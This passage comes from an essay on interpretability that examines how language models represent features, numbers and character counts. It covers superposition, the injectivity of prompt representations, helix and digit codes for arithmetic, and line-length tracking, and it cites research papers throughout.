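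How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is active in half of all inputs, independently of the others, about 81 per cent of inputs have two or more active features, and the pentagon is nearly useless. If each is active in 10 per cent of inputs, the figure is about 8 per cent. At 1 per cent, it is about 0.1 per cent, and inputs with exactly one active feature outnumber those with two or more by 49 to 1.

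Some combinations of features also cause no errors. Features 1 and 2 are neighbours, and the network reconstructs both perfectly when they are fully on. No other combination of strengths between 0 and 1 gives the same vector. A network can therefore reduce its errors by placing certain features next to each other.

### What survives when few features are on

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. One of its main tools is the restricted isometry condition, which Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao introduced in *Decoding by Linear Programming* (2005). This condition makes precise the idea that compression can nearly preserve structure as long as few features are on.

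For a grid of weights W and a whole number k, the restricted isometry constant δₖ is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₖ) |x|² ≤ |W x|² ≤ (1 + δₖ) |x|²

holds for every list x with at most k non-zero entries. If δₖ is 0, compression doesn't change the length of any such list. If it is 0.1, squared lengths change by at most 10 per cent.

The condition also covers distances. If x and y each have at most k features on, their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and W x − W y equals W(x − y). So a small δ₂ₖ means distances between activation vectors nearly match distances between the original lists. As long as δ₂ₖ is below 1, no two of these lists share an activation vector.

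In the pentagon, δ₁ is 0 and δ₂ is 0.809. Any two different lists, each with at most one feature on, therefore get different vectors, though the squared distance between the vectors may differ from that between the lists by as much as 81 per cent. But δ₃ is at least 1, because W maps the list (1, −0.618, 1, 0, 0), which has three non-zero entries, to (0, 0). That list is the difference between "features 1 and 3 at strength 1" and "feature 2 at strength 0.618", so W maps both of these to the same vector.

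Two dimensions are a harsh test. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, recall a standard result that random directions very probably meet the condition if m is at least some constant times

k ln(n/k)

For a million features with 100 active at a time, this expression is about 921. Large language models have vectors with thousands of entries, so superposition could in principle preserve distances between sparse lists quite well in a real model.

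Elhage and colleagues give two reasons for caution. First, compressed sensing methods can search for the sparse list that best explains a vector, whereas their network has only one step of weighted sums and a ReLU. Second, if each feature is on with a fixed probability, adding features means more of them are on at once. The number of features that fit then grows only in proportion to m, although the constant of proportionality can be large if the features are rare.

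Restricted isometry concerns distances between lists of features, in which every feature is separate from every other. The lists for "cat" alone, "tiger" alone and "Tuesday" alone, each at strength 1, are all √2 apart. An encoding that preserved these distances perfectly would put "cat" as far from "tiger" as from "Tuesday". The condition therefore preserves which features are on and how strongly, but it doesn't make similar features lie close together.

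### Does a higher readout mean a stronger feature?

For one feature in superposition, the obvious property to test against Maley's definition is position along that feature's direction, or its readout. If all the other features stay the same, the readout rises whenever the feature gets stronger. If another feature changes, the readout can rise even when the feature gets weaker. In the pentagon, feature 1 alone at strength 0.5 has a readout of 0.5. At strength 0.3, with feature 2 fully on, its readout is 0.3 + 0.309 = 0.609.

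Suppose at most one feature is on at a time. The readout for feature 1 is exact whenever feature 1 is on, but it can be as high as 0.309 when feature 1 is off and a neighbour is on, so a strength of 0.2 can have a lower readout than a strength of 0. The bias and the ReLU correct this by making the output for feature 1 equal to 0 for every strength up to 0.309, and to the strength minus 0.309 above that. The output therefore never falls as the strength rises. With a resolution just above 0.309, it meets both conditions for a homomorphism given in the discussion of strict and weak order.

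For sparse inputs, superposition makes an analog representation less precise but preserves its order. Inputs that activate several features at once can still break that order. But a thermometer also reads too high in direct sunlight, and we usually call that an error rather than a change of format.

Elhage and colleagues also showed that networks can compute with graded strengths in superposition. They trained networks with 40 units to output the absolute values of 100 features, whose strengths ranged from −1 to 1. Without superposition, each feature needs two units, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 units could handle only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, the networks used each unit for many features and still produced useful approximations of the absolute values. A network that treated each feature as either on or off couldn't do this task well.

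But the graded strengths were part of the experiment's design. In a real network, a feature might record only that something is present. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call a feature presence-coding if a linear classifier can recover a yes-or-no fact from it, such as whether the current token is the word "cat", and value-coding if a linear readout can recover a quantity, such as a coordinate or an angle. A presence-coding feature can have a direction and a varying activation without representing more or less of anything. So finding a direction in superposition doesn't establish that position along it is analog. A researcher would still have to check that the position follows some quantity.

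### Different prompts get different vectors

In the pentagon, the map from lists of features to vectors is one-to-one if at most one feature is on, but not if any combination can occur. Whether the shared vector has two contents depends on the theory of content, as it did with the frog. The vector (0.191, 0.588) could represent feature 2 and be wrong when features 1 and 3 cause it, or it could represent either possibility. A theory based on function would probably favour the first reading, since training rewarded the network for treating this vector as feature 2. The clash would then be a misrepresentation and wouldn't make the format ambiguous.

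*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a transformer language model almost surely gives every prompt a different vector at its last token. A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. At first, this result seems to remove the problem.

For any two different prompts, the proof treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. If the model's parts are smooth enough, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues constructed weights that give the two prompts different vectors, so the function isn't zero for all weights. Random initial weights therefore have no chance of giving both prompts the same vector. A training step can stretch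 or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it to zero volume, so the result still holds after training.

The theorem assumes that

- the vocabulary and the length of prompts are finite,
- the functions inside the units are analytic, a strong kind of smoothness that GELU, a common choice, has and ReLU lacks,
- the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, and
- training takes a finite number of gradient steps of limited size.

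Someone could still build a model with collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. Rounding, which happens on every digital chip, also breaks the assumptions.

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and computer code, and compared about 5 billion pairs in each of several models, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. No two vectors were within 0.000001 of each other, their threshold for a collision. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They report no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model in this test. Models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits had no collisions either.

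They also wrote a program that recovers a prompt from the model's vectors. It works from the first token onwards, trying candidate tokens until one produces the observed vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the vectors of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average.

This is consistent with the pentagon. When five strengths can each take any value between 0 and 1, some combinations must share a vector in two dimensions. Prompts can all have different vectors because there are only finitely many of them, and any finite number of points can have different positions even on a single line.

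A mapping can also be one-to-one without preserving structure. The jumbled thermometer and the random code are both one-to-one, but neither preserves order. The theorem holds even for random weights, before any training, so a model that has learned nothing about temperature still gives "The bath is cool", "The bath is warm" and "The bath is hot" three different vectors, which may be in any arrangement. The recovery program works without an orderly arrangement because it only checks whether a candidate's vector matches.

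Preserving structure also doesn't require a one-to-one map from prompts to vectors, since different vectors can give the same readout for temperature. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between vectors. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the closest two vectors in the first layer were only 0.001 apart. The program can tell such vectors apart, but the next layer might treat them as the same. The result does mean that when a probe fails to find information about the prompt, the information is still there. But its presence is enough for a representation only by the loosest standard Baker and colleagues describe.

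### When angles come only from packing

In the pentagon, the angles between feature directions don't match relations among the features, though on the mirroring view they might. The five features were independent of each other, and the network spread their directions out only to limit interference. If the features are equally important and equally rare, all 12 ways of arranging them around the pentagon (not counting rotations and reflections) have the same loss, so a feature could end up next to one with a similar meaning or an unrelated one.

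Suppose one network arranges its features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. No two features that are neighbours in the first network are neighbours in the second.

| Pairs of features | Dot product in the first network | Dot product in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| 1–3, 3–5, 5–2, 2–4, 4–1 | −0.809 | 0.309 |

The two networks encode the same features equally well. But if we show them each feature on its own and compare their patterns of similarity, as in representational similarity analysis, the correlation is −1.

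Liu and colleagues derived how superposition affects such scores in general. If two inputs have feature lists x and y, the dot product of their activation vectors is

(W x) · (W y) = xᵀ (WᵀW) y

WᵀW contains the dot products between all pairs of feature directions, so the similarity of two vectors depends both on which features the inputs share and on how the network arranged its feature directions. Suppose two networks encode the same n uncorrelated features in m dimensions, using independent random directions. When m is much smaller than n, the expected similarity score between the networks is about m/n. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the score is about 0.1, even though both networks encode the same features.

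Tight packing can also make similarity scores rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. In simulations, two networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than two with identical features, if the identical pair had less room to represent them. Liu and colleagues note that low scores for tightly packed networks fit an earlier finding that smaller models match other models less well. Some of the apparent convergence among large models could then come from looser packing rather than more similar content.

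To separate contents from packing, Liu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation vector as a longer list with few non-zero entries. Ideally, each entry stands for one feature. In simulations where the true features were known, a comparison based on the recovered lists scored close to 1 when there was enough room for sparse recovery, while the score for the raw vectors fell as the packing got tighter. The recovered lists also matched better than the raw vectors in pretrained vision and language models. This is expected if real models use superposition, but the evidence is indirect because nobody knows those models' true features. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far the neat shapes in their small networks carry over to large ones.

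These corrected scores are good evidence about whether two networks have the same features, but not about whether the angles between features mean anything, because the recovered lists don't include the angles.

Angles that come only from packing still affect what a network does. In the pentagon, WᵀW connects feature 1 to feature 2 with a weight of 0.309, even if one is "cat" and the other is "Tuesday". *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats such weights as a central issue for explaining a model's behaviour in general rather than on one example. Williams was right to ask for more than causal sensitivity, because the network's processing responds to the angle between "cat" and "Tuesday", but that angle doesn't help the network succeed by matching anything in the world.

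### When angles come from the data

Real features aren't independent, and Elhage and colleagues found that this changes the angles between them. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room, and side by side if there wasn't. With even less room, the network merged them into one direction. These angles reflect the data, but they don't form a simple scale of similarity, because two features that always occur together may be at right angles, just like two unrelated features in a network with enough room.

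Prieto and colleagues trained the same type of network on real text and got angles that look much more meaningful. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. With only 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The months of the year formed a circle in calendar order, and words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they tend to appear with.

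These arrangements follow from which words occur together. "January" appears more often with "February" and "December" than with "August", so the months already form a circular pattern of co-occurrence in this data. The overlaps also let the network use smaller weights. Suppose the column for "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.6, and its dot product with the column for "December" is 0.4. If both words appear, the overlap raises the readout for "Christmas" from 0.6 to the correct value of 1. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference, and they found that the network relied on it for rare words. In 81 per cent of test inputs that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better with the surrounding words than without them.

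Their results differ from those of Elhage and colleagues because the data differ. In the earlier experiments, features that occurred together still varied a lot independently, so a network that put them in the same place lost much of the information. In real text, relatively few broad patterns explain much of the co-occurrence between words, so a network can capture those patterns in few dimensions, with related words overlapping.

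The match is therefore real, and it passes a version of Artiga's test for use. If someone turned the column for "December" away from the column for "Christmas" and left everything else alone, the network would reconstruct "Christmas" less well. But the angles match co-occurrence in text, which resembles the calendar because people mention neighbouring months together.

The match also depends on how many dimensions the network has. In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it mostly arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it put every feature at right angles to the rest. In the networks trained on text, the clusters became weaker with 800 dimensions, but they came back when Prieto and colleagues penalised large weights during training, as developers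 of language models usually do. The months lost their order as the networks grew, while the Roman numerals from I to X kept theirs for longer. A network with enough dimensions can therefore encode the months as unrelated labels.

This is also difficult to apply to language models. "January" and "February" often appear within the same 20 paragraphs, but no single token is both words. If a model's vector for a token has a feature for each month the token could name, those features never occur together, and the earlier experiments suggest they might point in opposite directions. Features for the general topic of a passage could behave more like the ones Prieto and colleagues studied. Their network is deliberately simple, and they don't claim it captures everything about representations in language models.

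Some geometry comes instead from what the network has to compute. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using the 1,000 most populous cities. Each pair appeared only once, so the data contained no pattern of cities that often occur together. The network still learned to encode each city's coordinates. A linear readout fitted to some of the cities accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of the others.

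Subtracting two cities' coordinates is an easy way to work out the direction between them, and the network depended on those coordinates. Its accuracy was about 98 per cent. This fell to 93 per cent when Prieto and colleagues kept only the part of each vector that encoded the coordinates, and to 22 per cent when they removed that part. Two coordinates don't need superposition, since they fit in two dimensions at right angles. Adding dimensions to this network would therefore not remove the reason for arranging the cities as a map. In the text network, by contrast, the months lost their circle once there were enough dimensions for each month to have its own direction.

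## Do language models hold numbers as magnitudes or as digits?

The network that predicted directions between cities encoded their coordinates because it had to subtract them. Language models also have to calculate, and of the things they represent, numbers are the most like the readings on the two thermometers. A model could represent 347 as a magnitude slightly greater than the one it uses for 346, or as the digits 3, 4 and 7.

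Both forms are useful to a language model, because the same numeral can name a quantity or be a string to copy. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, give the example of 911. They asked models how similar pairs of whole numbers were, and found that a mix of two distances accounted for the answers: numerical distance on a logarithmic scale, and the number of single-character edits needed to turn one numeral into the other. By the second measure, 347 is as close to 947 as to 348. Changing the context reduced the mixing but didn't remove it.

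### Wrong answers

If a model represents numbers as magnitudes, noise should produce errors close to the true value, such as 345 or 350 for 347. If it represents them as digits, one faulty digit should produce errors such as 447 or 317, where the other two digits are right but the value may be far off.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) tested these predictions on Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, all with totals below 1,000, most of the model's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

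They also asked the model to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. A model that held numbers as noisy magnitudes should do worst when only the units differ, because those numbers are closest in value. The model was right 94 per cent of the time when the units differed, 97 per cent when the tens did and 92 per cent when the hundreds did.

Llama 3 has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so these errors can't be slips in writing out an answer one digit at a time. They are strong evidence that the model doesn't store only a noisy magnitude. But they don't show that it stores three separate digits, because a code that combines a magnitude with a remainder, such as the helix described below, produces the same kind of error.

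### Reading off the size

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), Zhu and colleagues looked for magnitude directly by training linear probes to recover numbers from activation vectors. Despite the title, the probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number, so equal steps in their output represent equal ratios between numbers, as on a slide rule. According to Levy and Geva, the predictions correlated strongly with the true values but were rarely exact.

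A linear probe's estimates can correlate closely with the true numbers and still be too inaccurate for exact arithmetic. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) describes linear probes on Mistral 7B that accounted for more than 99.8 per cent of the variation in the logarithms of numbers written as decimals or in scientific notation. If those logarithms have a standard deviation of 3, the unexplained 0.2 per cent leaves a typical error of √0.002 × 3, or about 0.13, which is nearly 10 per cent of the number. A readout for 347 could easily be 320 or 375, which is accurate enough for comparing 347 with 900 but not for exact addition. According to the paper, the probes were also overfitted to very specific prompt formats.

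The scale researchers find depends on the probe. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, gave six models numbers from 1 to 20 and from clusters around larger powers of ten. They reduced the activation vectors to one dimension in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, without using the numbers. Partial least squares (PLS) looks for a direction along which the vectors vary with the numbers. For each method they estimated β, the factor by which the gap between clusters grows with each tenfold increase. β is 10 on an evenly spaced scale and 1 on a logarithmic one.

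With PCA, β ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, so every scale was close to logarithmic or more compressed. With PLS, it ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. Mistral 7B showed the largest difference, with 1.05 under PCA and 14.87 under PLS, although the PLS figure is very uncertain and the two come from different layers. AlQuabeh and colleagues prefer PCA because PLS stretches the result towards its target. This is a fair reason to use PCA for measuring how the vectors are spaced overall, but later layers can use a direction that isn't the dominant one.

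Order along the PCA direction had a rank correlation above 0.9 in five of the six models, but a code that put five equal clusters in the right order and jumbled the numbers inside each would score 1 − 1/5², or 0.96. Random strings of letters, matched in length to the numbers, also scored 0.89 in two models, so some of the apparent ordering by magnitude may reflect the length of the numeral. AlQuabeh and colleagues did not change any activations to test whether the models used this order.

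In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether language models use their internal representations of numbers. He compared distances between the vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 with differences between the numbers and between their logarithms. The distances matched the logarithmic differences better at every layer he examined in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, the distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the logarithmic differences and 0.51 to 0.69 with the differences between the numbers.

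However, 16 of his 17 numbers above nine end in zero, so the experiment could hardly have detected a part of the representation that tracks the last digit. He planned to test for repeating patterns only if the smooth scales fitted badly, and he never ran that test.

Cacioli then pushed activations along a direction fitted to the numbers' logarithms while the models compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". In layer 5 of Llama, this shifted the answers about four times as much as pushes in random directions, though the average shift was only 2.8 percentage points. In layer 23, where the match with logarithms was strongest, it had barely more effect than a random push. The fit is weak evidence that the direction encodes size, because with 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions some direction always fits perfectly. Mistral had similar geometry, yet it scored 50 per cent, the level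 of guessing, when asked which of two ordinary numerals was larger. By Maley's definition, these vectors contain an analog representation of size, with coarse resolution for large numbers, but it is clearest in different layers from those where Cacioli found an effect.

### A dial for each digit

Levy and Geva looked for digits with circular probes. A probe of this kind maps an activation vector to a point on a circle, and training pushes the point for a digit t towards

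(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

so the ten digits lie 36 degrees apart and 9 is next to 0. They trained a separate probe for each digit on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested the probes on the other 200. All the digits came out right 91 per cent of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent for Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. When they wrote the numbers in other bases, accuracy was typically below 20 per cent, though base 5 did better. A single circle with 2,000 positions identified the number less than 1 per cent of the time.

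To test whether Llama used these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the signs of both coordinates on one digit's circle in layer 3. This half turn should add 5 to the digit, modulo 10, so applying it to the tens digit should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and a nearby one in about half. A comparable change along a linear direction succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but most of the failures remain unexplained. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other copies of the number, or may have moved some of the information before layer 3.

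### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the linear and circular accounts of how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5, 77.2 and 98 per cent of the time, respectively. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found patterns in number vectors that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers.

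They model the vector for a number a as a weighted combination of nine quantities. One is a itself. The other eight are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

which give a position on each of four circles. With one circle and one line, the numbers would wind around like the thread of a screw, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a generalized helix. The table shows where it puts three numbers.

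| Number | Line | Circle of 100 | Circle of 10 | Circle of 5 | Circle of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 37 | 133.2° | 252° | 144° | 180° |
| 87 | 87 | 313.2° | 252° | 144° | 180° |
| 38 | 38 | 136.8° | 288° | 216° | 0° |

The numbers 37 and 87 have the same positions on the three small circles, because they leave the same remainders when divided by 10, 5 and 2, but the line and the large circle separate them by size. The numbers 37 and 38 are almost together on the line and the large circle but well apart on the small circles. A later layer can therefore combine a rough size with an exact remainder to get the exact number. For example, if the position on the line corresponds to about 39 and the circle of 10 gives a remainder of 7, the number is 37.

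This also explains errors that look like wrong digits. If noise moves the line's reading to 43, the nearest number ending in 7 is 47, so the answer is off by exactly 10. An answer of 447 instead of 347 could also come from an error in size that leaves the last two digits intact, so it doesn't require the model to have a separate slot for the hundreds digit.

Levy and Geva's probes also cannot separate the two explanations. On a circle that encodes only the tens digit, 30 and 39 are both at 108 degrees and 40 is at 144. On the helix's circle of period 100, the position changes smoothly, with 30 at 108 degrees, 39 at 140.4 and 40 at 144. But a probe can rotate the whole circle back by 16.2 degrees, which puts the numbers from 30 to 39 between 91.8 and 124.2 degrees, all nearer to 108 than to any other digit's position. With little noise, the smooth circle would therefore pass the digit test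 perfectly. A better test would be to check whether 39 lies closer to 30 or to 40 on the tens circle.

### Adding angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with one from another run. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the vector for that number with the helix's approximation of the vector for the right one. They repeated this with three other approximations and with the real vector, and measured how much each raised the model's score for the right answer. The table gives each approximation's largest rise at any layer, as a percentage of the real vector's. The "main directions" approximation keeps only the nine directions in which the vectors vary most, and the polynomial is a smooth curve with nine terms and no circles.

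| Task | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | Main directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 37% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 39% | 83% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 62% | 85% |

For addition and subtraction, the smooth curve does much worse than the helix, which is strong evidence that the model needs the remainders. The two are equal for division and close for multiplication, so whether GPT-J uses a magnitude or something more like digits depends partly on the task. For both division and multiplication, the main directions beat the helix, so the vectors contain useful structure that the helix leaves out. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not have the original helix's effect on addition, which rules out the worry that nine quantities can fit anything.

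Removing the line makes little difference in any row. The circle with period 100 already gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position, so this result doesn't show that size is unimportant. The line would matter more over a wider range, but the pattern is less regular there. In GPT-J, the representations jump along their main direction of variation at 100, where numerals gain a third digit.

The circles turn addition into rotation. On the circle of 10, 17 is at 252 degrees and 35 is at 180. The angles add up to 432 degrees, which is 72 after a full turn, and 72 degrees is the position for 2. On the circle of 100, 61.2 and 126 degrees make 187.2, the position for 52. Nothing has to carry the 1, as someone adding digits would. A network can add angles by multiplying coordinates, because

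cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and similarly for the sine. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for the sum in all three models and took it as compelling evidence of this method, known as the Clock algorithm. But another method could produce the same helix, and they cite a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues in which separate neurons apply many rules of thumb.

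If the Clock account is right, the helix meets a demanding version of the homomorphism criterion, because an operation on the vehicles matches addition and the network relies on that match. Parts of the helix also meet Maley's definition. Position along the line is analog for the number's size, and the angle on the circle of 10 is analog for the remainder after dividing by 10, as a minute hand's angle is for minutes past the hour. The circle of 2 has only two positions, so it is closer to a label for odd and even. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the distance between two numbers' whole vectors rises and falls periodically as the difference between the numbers grows. For example, 47 is at the same point as 37 on all three small circles, but half a turn from 42 on two of them.

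### When a repeating pattern isn't a circle

Researchers often detect these codes with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a set of values repeats at each period. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that a strong peak at some period is weak evidence of such a code on its own. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. The counts rise and fall with the last digit because people write round numbers more often, but knowing that 40 is common doesn't help distinguish 37 from 38.

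They therefore trained several networks of about 300 million weights on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network, scored 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed at chance even though the period-10 pattern in its embeddings was stronger than the transformer's. Its embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied so much in other ways that the groups for different digits overlapped.

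When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to how common it was, the Fourier peaks remained but the transformer's score fell to chance. A model must therefore learn from the contexts in which numbers appear for their remainders to become separable. The peaks alone don't establish what format a model uses, since the frequencies of numbers are enough to produce them.

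Other evidence suggests that large models do have usable circular representations of numbers. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), probes built from sines and cosines decoded numbers from the embeddings of several models with nearly perfect accuracy, though OLMo 2 32B didn't fit this sinusoidal pattern. Less precise embeddings accounted for some of the models' arithmetic errors, and moving those embeddings closer to the pattern improved the answers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends the decoding to numbers in ordinary sentences, across six models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that periodic features fitted to addition in Llama also steer its answers about cyclic concepts, while keeping their base-10 periods.

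### Different tokenizers, different models

The evidence for a digit code doesn't seem to depend on whether the tokenizer splits numerals into digits. Levy and Geva's circular probes worked about equally well on Llama 3, which has whole tokens up to 999, and Mistral, which has one token per digit. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) also found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds under both kinds of tokenizer. Changing one group altered the model's answer at that digit. This supports digits more directly than the circular probes do, because adding with continuous circular representations wouldn't require separate groups of neurons for each place.

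The tokenizer matters more when a model learns only addition. Fu and colleagues found that models developed circles when numbers were split into several tokens, because each output token is then a remainder after division by 1,000. When each number was a single token, whether circles appeared depended on the training method.

Models also differ in how much the circles matter. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 4 12B, which writes numbers one digit at a time, on sums and differences presented as text or images. For each condition, they searched for 22 directions in which swapping the coordinates between two problems would swap the answers. The 11 directions that best fitted repeating patterns recovered only 23 per cent of the effect, compared with 84 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. The helix is therefore not a general description of how language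 models represent numbers.

The directions for text recovered only about half the effect when reused for the same operation on images, but rotating and rescaling the changes first raised this to 91.4 per cent. The differences between numbers therefore have nearly the same shape for text and images. However, a match between two sets of vectors doesn't show whether that shape follows the sizes of the numbers.

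Juan and colleagues then set aside the nine directions that determine which digit comes next. They could still identify numbers from the remaining 13 with 75.5 per cent accuracy, against 5 per cent by chance, even though those numbers hadn't been used to fit the directions. When two answers had the same first digit, swapping their coordinates along these 13 directions left that digit alone and changed the second one as intended in 77.6 per cent of cases. They conclude that the model forms an abstract number and then writes it out. But if the swap turns 52 into 57, the 13 directions could hold either the number's value or just its second digit.

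### Counting characters along a curve

Numerals already give the model digits, so a more revealing case is a quantity that the model has to work out from text that contains no numeral for it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. Much of the text that models train on has lines of limited width, so predicting the next token includes predicting when a line will end. The model receives only tokens, which vary in length, so it has to estimate how many characters the line already contains.

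In the main example, earlier lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42, which leaves room for eight more. The next word should be "aluminum", which takes up ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break. After a couple of lines, it reliably predicts where lines should break for widths from 15 to 150 characters.

A linear probe after layer 1 accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the character count. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the model places the counts on a straight line. When they averaged the vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve (a representation manifold), and six dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of their variation.

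They also found ten features that are active over overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count increases. Two or three features are active at once, and their relative strengths give positions in between, so ten features can approximate all 150 points. If each feature were only a label for its range, the model couldn't locate a count within that range.

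The curve has ripples. Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, vectors for counts further apart point in somewhat opposite directions, and vectors for counts further apart still are similar again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest. The ripples therefore come from packing many values into few dimensions, as interference does in superposition, and not from decimal digits. The counts stay in order along the curve, but the straight-line distance between two vectors doesn't always grow with the difference between their counts.

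Packing explains why the curve bends so much, but the bending also lets an attention head compare the current character count with the line width. The token for the previous line break represents the width of that line on a similar curve. If the count and the width were both single magnitudes, the head's dot product would multiply them. The score would be 45 × 50 = 2,250 with five characters left and 40 × 60 = 2,400 with 20 left, so a high score wouldn't mean that the end of the line was near.

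Now suppose each quantity is an angle, at 6 degrees per character, and the head first rotates the count forward by 30 degrees. The dot product of the count and the width then depends only on how many characters are left. A count of 45 moves from 270 to 300 degrees, which is also the angle for a width of 50, so the dot product is 1. A count of 35 and a width of 40 also give 1. With 20 characters left, the angles differ by 90 degrees and the dot product is 0.

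Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real, more complicated curves. Before a head applies its weights, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity is close to 1 where the count is slightly below the width. One head alone couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together cover the whole range.

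Their outputs add up to a new curve that represents the number of characters left. Near the end of the model, this number and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a linear readout can subtract one from the other, as in the bath and pool example. In real text, a boundary fitted to the averages separated line breaks from other tokens fairly well. When a line break was paired with another token, the boundary ranked the line break higher 91 per cent of the time.

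Interventions confirmed that the model uses both curves. Removing the six dimensions for the character count made predictions much worse only where a line break came next. Replacing the average vector for a count of 42 with the one for another count changed whether the model broke the line, and so did changing the number of characters left.

This is the clearest case so far of structural representation in Shea and Mallory's sense. The model has one vehicle for the count and another for the width, and an attention head computes a relation between them that represents the remaining space. The count is also analog on Maley's account if we take the magnitude to be position along the curve. Its resolution is limited, since probes for the exact count after layer 1 were typically off by about five characters. We would expect small errors like these from a magnitude code.

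The mechanism can also fail when the heads that count characters attend to the wrong place. They normally attend to the previous line break, but in listings of changes to computer code they also attend to "@@", which can mark a new place to start counting. When Gurnee and colleagues put "@@" into the aluminum prompt, the heads attended to it as well, and the model stopped predicting the line break. They tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly came from code or marked divisions in text. Strings that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

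## How are days, places and categories laid out in activation space?

Numbers and character counts run from small to large, so a vehicle can increase and decrease with them. Many other things a language model represents have a different structure. The days of the week repeat in a cycle, cities are spread over a globe, and mammals don't come before or after birds. Before testing whether a layout matches such contents, we have to decide which of their relations it should preserve.

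### A ring of weekdays

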